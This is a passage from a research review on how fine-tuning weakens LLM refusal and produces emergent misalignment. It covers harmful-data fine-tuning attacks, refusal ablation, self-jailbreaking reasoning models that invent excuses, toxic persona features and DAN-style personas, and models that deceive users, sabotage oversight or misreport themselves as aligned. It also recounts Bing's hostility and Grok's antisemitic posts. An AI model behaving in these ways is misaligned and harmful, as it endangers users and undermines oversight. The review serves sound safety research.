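In the original model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the refusal score never overtook it. This suggests that harmless training had strengthened an ordinary tendency to answer, which then outweighed a refusal signal that was still present.

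Harmful training may act more directly on refusal. *RefusalGuard*, another 2026 study, trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and reported that activity along the model's refusal directions fell steadily during training. The two studies used different measures and data, so they don't establish that the two kinds of training work differently.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the original model's, which recovered 96.9% of the original margin. This recovery is less impressive because almost no computation remains after the final layer, so copying its output nearly copies the original model's choice of the next word.

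Repairs that use very little data are more informative. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, after training on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a single harmful request paired with a refusal. The table gives its attack success rates for models first trained on 100 harmful examples.

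| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One example can't teach a model which of the many other requests are harmful, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to refuse them. Mistral and Qwen also each returned to near its original rate instead of refusing everything, which looks more like recovering an old restraint than learning a new one.

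Restored refusal still doesn't show which side the harmful training had changed, since strengthening restraint could also offset a stronger drive.

Guo and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, without any retraining, by starting the model's replies with an apology. This is another sign that safety survives, but the drop could also happen without any surviving safety training, because Qi, Panda and colleagues had found that a similar opening made base models almost harmless. The 100 ordinary examples also lowered the same model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.1% to 47.2%, so they clearly changed more than refusal.

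### Why so little training is enough

Part of the explanation may be that models' refusals often begin with the same words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the openings of responses to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 normal instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses to normal instructions but more than 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

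The team calls these stock refusals outliers in the model's output distribution, the range of text it would normally produce, because they are unlikely given how the model otherwise writes and hardly vary with the request. The team hypothesizes that a model learns them quickly as a special case, with few links to its other abilities, and that later training easily overwrites them.

To test this, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including for requests it had not seen. They also measured the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the weights. It was 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for natural responses that explained what was wrong with each request. The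 model therefore seemed to memorise a stock refusal much as it would any other phrase.

If the hypothesis is right, natural refusals should last longer. The team gave base models safety training with either fixed or natural refusals, then trained them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. In Llama-3-8B, this second round of training raised the share of harmful responses from 41.9% to 79.8% with fixed refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% with natural ones. Natural refusals held up better, but the model still lost much of its safety, so stock phrasing can't fully explain the loss.

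Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also found that refusals survived better when the original model had assigned them a higher probability. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.67 for individual combinations of model and data, but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. They caution that this measure predicts forgetting but may not cause it.

The single-example repair suggests another reason. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the weight changes that restore safety lie mostly along a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training. A small amount of data could therefore make a model much more likely to refuse or comply. Neither explanation requires the model to learn a new aim, since overwriting a stock phrase or reversing a few weight changes would be enough.

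### Ability that was already there

Compliance alone doesn't show how much ability refusal was holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated this for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They trained the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, then measured two things separately. One was how often a model complied with dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The other was its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. They multiplied the two:

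effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the change in this score when the safeguards are removed. On the biology requests, most of the original Llama models complied less than 5% of the time, while the altered ones complied up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed with training, but it rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest. If both models complied 95% of the time, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. The safety gap therefore grew with size in both model families.

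Fifty-one examples could not have taught the larger models so much more than the smaller ones, and accuracy was about the same before training as after. The models must have acquired the knowledge earlier, and the training got them to use it to answer dangerous requests. Refusal ablation, which gives the models no harmful answers to learn from, also raised compliance without reducing accuracy.

The score grows with model size partly because of how it is calculated. Once nearly every altered model complies, the score mostly reflects accuracy, and larger models know more. A model that guessed among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so even one with no relevant knowledge could score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues call the score a proxy, because a model that answers harmless questions correctly may do worse on dangerous ones.

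Fine-tuning had side effects here as well. On open-ended trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, while ablation made little difference. The drop did not show up on the multiple-choice test.

### Models that argue themselves into complying

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which leaves a record of what comes between a harmful request and a harmful answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examines models trained to reason on harmless material, mostly problems in mathematics, science and programming. After this training, some models complied with harmful requests after producing their own excuse for doing so. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, for example, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although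 the user had not said so.

Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of justification a user might put in a jailbreak prompt. They tested models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 plainly harmful requests. The models' attack success rate rose from below 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% afterwards. They used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences in the written reasoning. In 250 examples that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5 had found 93.0% of the cases, and 93.9% of those it flagged were correct.

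The models mostly made excuses for requests they had identified as harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% as unsafe. One of the models, s1.1, did not simply copy its excuses from its training data. Its 1,000 training examples contained none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user".

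This resembles moral disengagement, in which people justify an act so that they don't condemn themselves for it as they usually would. But self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The rest need another explanation, and even when the model wrote an excuse, it may already have been likely to comply.

Yong and Bach looked for earlier causes by measuring two directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. They found the compliance direction by comparing helpful responses with refusals, and the perceived-harmfulness direction by comparing responses that called a prompt unsafe with responses that called it safe. At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly negative in the original model and strongly positive after reasoning training. The training had therefore shifted the model towards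 complying before it wrote any excuse.

This could be a stronger push to solve whatever problem the user sets. Math and programming exercises nearly always call for a solution, so a model trained on them gets a lot of practice answering and almost none declining. But the compliance direction puts helping and refusing at opposite ends of one scale, so a weaker tendency to refuse would also raise the score.

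The excuses still had their own effect. Yong and Bach paused the model at self-jailbreaking sentences and had it rewrite each one until the excuse was gone. On average, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. A model can represent a request as harmful at the start of its reasoning and as less harmful a few sentences later. In the toy model, the excuse would partly close the gate that lets restraint act.

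Steering experiments support this. Without steering, the model outlined how to carry out the harmful request in about 90% of the tested cases. The more the researchers increased perceived harmfulness just after the excuse, the more often the model refused. This is good evidence that the signal can influence the answer, but the steering may also have made the model more likely to refuse in general, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

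The researchers then retrained the model with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning added to the original training data. It refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, but this no longer led to harmful answers, and the model's compliance score was lower. Self-jailbreaking seems to matter most when training has already made a model more likely to comply.

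## Training that produces harm nobody asked for

Training that removes refusal makes a model do harmful things when users ask for them, but some training also makes a model do them unprompted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models only to write insecure code, which has flaws an attacker could exploit. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some of the answers argued for enslaving humans.

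The training data paired 6,000 requests for help with Python code with answers that each contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. The code hardly differed, so the effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about their author. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

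Harm nobody asked for could come from a drive that the training added or, if restraint normally acts even on neutral prompts, from an existing drive that the training released. A model that never learned to refuse can help distinguish the two.

### Bad advice for a model that never learned to refuse

OpenAI's 2025 study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

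They tested the copies on 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical, but a wish for more power was not enough. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered the request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every area, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

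The researchers then repeated the experiment with their helpful-only GPT-4o. Before training on wrong advice, 7% of the model's answers counted as misaligned, nearly all of them in a few narrow areas. In about half of these answers, the model responded to a harmless question about a personal problem by recommending suicide and giving instructions. Most of the others were unsolicited lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model showed no general malice on the other prompts. After the training, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained version.

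This result distinguishes missing restraint from an added drive more clearly than any other so far. If refusal had been holding back a general drive to harm, the helpful-only model should have shown that drive from the start, and it mostly didn't. A loss of refusal also can't explain why the model became malicious after training on bad advice, because it had no refusal training to undo. The bad-advice training must have added a drive or greatly strengthened one that had little effect before.

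The researchers think the 7% arose because OpenAI had trained the helpful-only model to answer requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, and this training spilled over into conversations where nobody had asked for such things. If so, teaching a model to comply can itself add a narrow drive to harm, which refusal ablation would not do. Further training on harmless human-written data raised the model's misalignment to as much as three times its original level, but almost all of the increase was in areas where it already misbehaved. Only training on the wrong advice and insecure code made it broadly malicious.

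A helpful-only model still has some restraint. It has learned to behave like a helpful assistant, which could prevent a lot of harm even if the model never refuses a request. The comparison therefore rules out lost refusal as the main cause of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't rule out the loss of some other restraint.

### Learning from its own answers

In the experiments above, the models learned to imitate answers that the researchers supplied. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. The OpenAI team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it this way, using a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. Both versions became misaligned, but here the helpful-only version became substantially more so.

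The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a malicious answer once in 1,000 attempts and a helpful-only model once in 50. If the grader rewards wrong answers and the malicious ones are also wrong, training will initially reinforce malice 20 times as often in the helpful-only model. Restraint would then block harmful outputs and also slow the growth of a drive to harm, because the model would rarely produce the behaviour that training could reward.

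The researchers did not test this explanation, and the comparison has weaknesses. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some areas, so it had less restraint rather than none. Long training also made the models incoherent, so the researchers compared the latest version of each that still wrote mostly coherent text, and these versions may have had different amounts of training.

A reward is also a much cruder signal than thousands of written answers, since it measures only how well the model did. Yet it was enough to produce broad misalignment. The researchers infer that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

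The models' written reasoning hints at what that representation might be. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT before answering. After training that rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy", AntiGPT or DAN, the supposedly unrestricted persona from the jailbreak prompts.

### The toxic persona feature

To look for such a character in GPT-4o's activations, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

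x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on a particular token. The autoencoder is called sparse because nearly all of the strengths are zero on any one token. Researchers have to decide in advance what they are looking for when they compute a direction from a difference of averages, but with a sparse autoencoder they can find a feature first and then work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

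The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's strength before and after training the model on wrong answers, and picked 1,000 candidates from those that had grown stronger. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to toxic speech, especially quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

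Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Across the advice and code datasets, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

The researchers' explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to write as many kinds of character, including villains. Suppose developers later train it to give bad advice about brakes. This training tends to strengthen a character who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. But the same character would also suggest robbing a bank, and the model now does that too. The harmful drive is new to the assistant's behaviour, although the ability to write as a villain came from pretraining.

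*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* later tested whether the broad effect depends on what the model already represents. It identified a small set of persona directions in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates instead had almost no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These results strongly support the view that fine-tuning brings a pre-existing drive into use, at least in the model and training domains studied.

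The toxic persona feature doesn't account for every kind of misbehaviour. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less factual, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did. The kind of misbehaviour also varied with the bad data used in training. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

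The feature's activity in persona jailbreaks and the mentions of DAN in o3-mini's reasoning suggest that these jailbreaks and bad-advice training may use some of the same representations. Researchers could test whether such jailbreaks depend on the feature by subtracting it while a jailbreak is working and checking whether the model starts to refuse.

The feature's activity can rise before tests detect any misbehaviour. It increased substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The team also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the feature was more active, and in other tests the model more often deceived users and sabotaged oversight. A score of 0% on neutral prompts is therefore weak evidence that training has added no drive to harm.

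### Fast repairs that may not last

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. Misalignment on the 44 prompts practically disappeared within 200 examples. Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, worked nearly as well and left 0.5% misalignment, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels by the end of retraining.

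One safety example was enough to restore refusal after a fine-tuning attack. Since so little training can undo both changes, we can't tell from the speed of a repair whether a model had lost restraint or gained a harmful drive.

A model may also still have the drive after countermeasures are applied. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined common countermeasures, including harmless training after the misaligned data. The resulting models could behave well on simple questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the egregious behaviour came back when the researchers added cues from the original training context to the questions. Harmless training had apparently taught the models when not to act on the drive, without removing it. In these cases a restraint did hold back a general drive to harm, but only because the earlier training had created or strengthened that drive.

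### Persona features rise and safety features fall

OpenAI's analysis concentrated on features that became stronger. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also looked for features that became weaker, which could reveal a loss of restraint other than refusal. Their August 2026 paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reports results for four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come only from the topic.

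After training on harmful advice, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while training on good advice had almost no such effect. Most of the features that changed the most had no obvious connection with safety. Among those that did, all four models showed more activity in features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and less in features for refusal, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

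Vetter and colleagues then tested features from both groups. In Gemma 3 27B, they added a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. This made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the persona-type features they selected could cause misalignment this way, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

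They also tried to repair the misaligned models by adding back features that the harmful training had weakened. The table shows results for models trained on harmful medical advice.

| Model | Feature added back | Misaligned answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about its role as an assistant | 22.9% → 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% → 2.5% |
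| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% → 1.3% |

Subtracting a persona feature sometimes worked just as well. Harmful training therefore seems to strengthen harmful persona features while weakening others, and correcting either change can be enough. But the repairs don't prove that the weakened features had been restraining anything. Adding a strong push to speak like a polite assistant could override a villainous persona even if politeness played no part in keeping the original model harmless. A more direct test would subtract the weakened features from a model that hasn't had the harmful training. If malicious answers appeared, those features must have been restraining harmful behavior.

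To investigate where the persona features come from, the team searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these documents did not produce misalignment without also making the models incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o mini write questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

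Training on text about villains was therefore not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that an example of an assistant giving a villain's answer would do this much more directly than a web page. They caution that some property of text written by a language model could also explain the difference.

### Doubts about a general evil persona

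Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona obscures a simpler pattern. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activation on each prompt was from its average activation on the harmful training data:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

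They then fine-tuned the model and rated its answers. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Harm that surprises an observer can therefore be fairly predictable from the model's representations.

If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, the results should resemble those of a model instructed to be evil. In four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 when Li and colleagues told the original models to act maliciously. The results differed in this way for most of the models, but not all. The correlation was 0.69 for an instructed Gemma model and −0.66 for an instructed Olmo model, which is almost the same as after fine-tuning.

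Their results on steering directions are a bigger problem for the idea of a single drive to harm. In Olmo, the misalignment directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as programming tasks or programming tasks as advice, reduced the effect by about half on average.

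This conflicts with the finding that four unrelated domains share a core of persona directions, and the two studies don't show which result is more general. Li and colleagues' evidence counts against one universal direction, but it is compatible with an added drive. In the toy model, the drive D can rise by 4 on prompts that resemble the training data and hardly at all on distant ones. An evaluator who tested only distant prompts would miss the increase, just as one who left out the right contextual cues could miss conditional misalignment.

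A model can also act maliciously without describing itself as malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one of six kinds of harmful data. They then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the models that described themselves as aligned answered 350 questions ten times each, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

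These models also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model identified its harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14% of the time. A single, coherent evil character should not behave like this. The early activation results suggest an explanation. The directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were almost perpendicular within each model, so training could strengthen one without much affecting the other. An evaluator who relied on models' self-descriptions would therefore judge some of the most harmful models safe.

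Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times each. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time, which rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Across the four models, the consistency of repeated answers in the same role fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general.

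General incompetence doesn't explain the extra change, because none of the four models showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge test. A model that can't keep a steady character should become erratic, but it isn't obvious why it would become malicious. Costa and Vicente therefore present the collapse as an addition to a shift towards darker characters. If a stable assistant character normally keeps a model harmless, its collapse could be the loss of restraint that the helpful-only comparison did not rule out.

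### Overtraining and lost alignment

Other researchers attribute more of the harm to lost alignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The models had to complete 240 sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. When a sentence began with betrayal by a trusted person, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship," while one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

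Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in one run. Emergent misalignment from insecure code is therefore far from universal, although Vetter and colleagues used harmful advice to produce emergent misalignment in all four of their much smaller models. The OpenAI team found that wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, so the choice of data may explain some of the difference.

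In the runs that became misaligned, models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. Stopping training there would have avoided the problem with little loss of coding performance. A model can evidently learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that broad misalignment develops because it is easier for training to find than misbehaviour confined to one task. The late onset is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that argument, under which broad misalignment should appear first.

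Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models with the best initial alignment deteriorated most (r = −0.60), and this held after they accounted for model size. They interpret this as the erosion of existing alignment rather than the appearance of something new, which would mean that fine-tuning weakens restraint. They acknowledge that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The correlation could also arise because models with higher initial scores have more room to decline.

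Two of their other results are hard to explain by erosion alone. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, which had no assistant training to erode, each became misaligned in one of two runs. Eroding a restraint can only expose a drive that already exists, so it doesn't explain why a model would describe a shooting in response to a neutral sentence, unless it already had a strong tendency to write such endings. OpenAI's helpful-only model is also hard to explain this way, since it became as misaligned as the safety-trained model despite having less safety training to erode.

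### Does refusal fall when misalignment rises?

If emergent misalignment were mainly a loss of refusal, the models that became most misaligned should also refuse much less. EMERGE, a benchmark released in November 2026, measures both misalignment and refusal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to test eight open models before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 harmful datasets. The benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and hostility to humans, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data.

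For each behaviour, let r be the share of misaligned answers before training and r′ the share afterwards. The score is

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If discriminatory answers went from 10% to 55%, the shift would be 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The last column is the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

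| Model | All behaviours | Dangerous content | Discrimination | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.21 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.9 |
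| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Refusal changed little, and all three Gemma models refused slightly more often after the training that made them misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct answers produced an average shift of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the matching harmful data, so the content of the harmful answers caused most of the change. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be near zero only because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture.

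The refusal figures are less decisive than they look, because they average over all eight behaviours, and many of the test items, such as factual questions, give a model no reason to refuse. In Ministral, the share of answers with dangerous content rose by 58 percentage points. If refusal had fallen by the same amount on the requests used to measure this and nowhere else, the average over eight equally weighted behaviours would have dropped by only about 7 points, close to the 6.3 that Domingues and colleagues measured. Ministral may therefore have become much less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence.

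The Gemma 3 models are better evidence of a change that doesn't depend on refusal. Their dangerous content rose by less than 10 percentage points, while their discriminatory answers rose by about 18 and their answers hostile to humans by about 25.

The discrimination items also avoid most of the problem with averages. Each describes a situation involving different social groups and asks a question that can't be answered from the description. The unbiased response is that there isn't enough information, and picking someone by stereotype counts as bias. EMERGE leaves refusals out of this score. When Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only items they could score both before and after fine-tuning, the results correlated perfectly with the original ones. The rise in stereotyping therefore came largely from questions the models were already answering before the harmful training,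 where there was no refusal to remove.

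## What deployed systems show

In most laboratory jailbreaks, the user wants a harmful answer. Some chatbots have also turned hostile in public, insulting people or praising a dictator, which looks more like human aggression. Microsoft explained such incidents with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and xAI did the same for Grok in July 2025. Both companies mainly blamed the text the model was reading rather than its training, so the incidents have something in common with jailbreaks.

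### Bing and the long conversation

In early February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine for a limited group of users. Within about a week, it had insulted users, lied to them and manipulated them emotionally, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says talking to Bing for too long*. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes the chatbot telling a user, "I have been a good Bing," after accusing the user of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy it.

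Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke Bing into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. The post added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

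When a user is hostile, reflecting the user's tone pushes the model towards hostility. The insult is the instigation, and the model continues the conversation in the same style, as it would a friendly one. This doesn't require any loss of restraint. Confusion is harder to classify. A model that loses track of the question might also lose track of its instructions about how to behave, but Microsoft mentioned only losing track of questions. Confusion alone would also be more likely to produce irrelevant answers than accusations.

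Bing's earlier replies may have made its later ones worse. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma expressed much less frustration when they hid its earlier replies from it. If Bing worked similarly, each accusation became part of the text that shaped the next reply.

Microsoft announced in a follow-up post that it was limiting conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, and that the context had to be cleared after each session. These changes removed the user's provocations, the model's hostile replies and the possible confusion at once, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was also experimenting with letting users customise the chatbot's tone, which would address the mirroring more directly.

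### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok replies publicly on the social network X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a deleted post quoted by CBS News, it named Hitler as the person to deal with what it called anti-white hate. It defended that answer in another post.

xAI traced the behaviour to an update late on 7 July that added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok normally received. The language model itself had not changed. About 16 hours later, the company switched Grok off on X. Its staff then tested the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and blamed three. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation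 engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging. They also led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to go along with earlier posts when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

This account includes both a stronger push towards harmful output and a weaker restraint on it. The instructions to be engaging and to match the tone don't mention harm and would produce chatty posts in a thread about tomatoes, but in a hateful thread they push the model towards hate. The line about causing offence could weaken restraint by giving the model permission to offend, and could also strengthen the push by describing a character for it to play. xAI's statement that Grok followed the thread and failed to refuse describes only the outcome, which would be the same whether refusal had weakened or a stronger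 push had overridden it.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) instead points to an instruction from the previous weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the day of the incident. PolitiFact reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests a strong ordinary drive to do what users want. Grok attributed its behaviour to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI says the model was the same throughout, and a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

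A few lines of instructions can't teach a model antisemitic tropes, so Grok must have learned them earlier or picked them up from the posts it was reading. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* argues that a model that saw such material in pretraining can imitate its style and substance. This fits the evidence that training on bad advice brings out villainous characters a model can already write. But a model that can write like a Nazi doesn't necessarily have a tendency to do so that only restraint holds back.

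xAI's tests are the best causal evidence from either incident, because changing the instructions while keeping the same model is an experiment. However, the company published no figures. It also says that it checked its repair by simulating the threads that had triggered the bad posts. To find out whether the instructions had added a general drive towards hostility, it would also have needed to leave them in place and test Grok on neutral threads. If Grok had praised Hitler in reply to a question about tomatoes, mirroring could not have been the whole explanation.

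xAI says it switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage", so users were apparently also provoking it more while the faulty instructions were active. Some of the hostile output may have come from this extra provocation.

xAI deleted the added instructions and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that revised instructions also told Grok not to engage directly when it detected manipulation or provocation. Blocking posts and telling Grok not to engage both add restraint, which could work whether the original problem was a weak restraint or a strong push.

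### Provocation that mostly fails

Users often provoke Grok, and it usually responds calmly. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025, totalling almost 1.1 million posts. They report that when users try to bait, mislead or disrupt the chatbot, it typically deflects with a neutral or playful reply. In one thread about AI going on a three-day bender, a user asked whether AI can drink. Grok answered that it has no body, then offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

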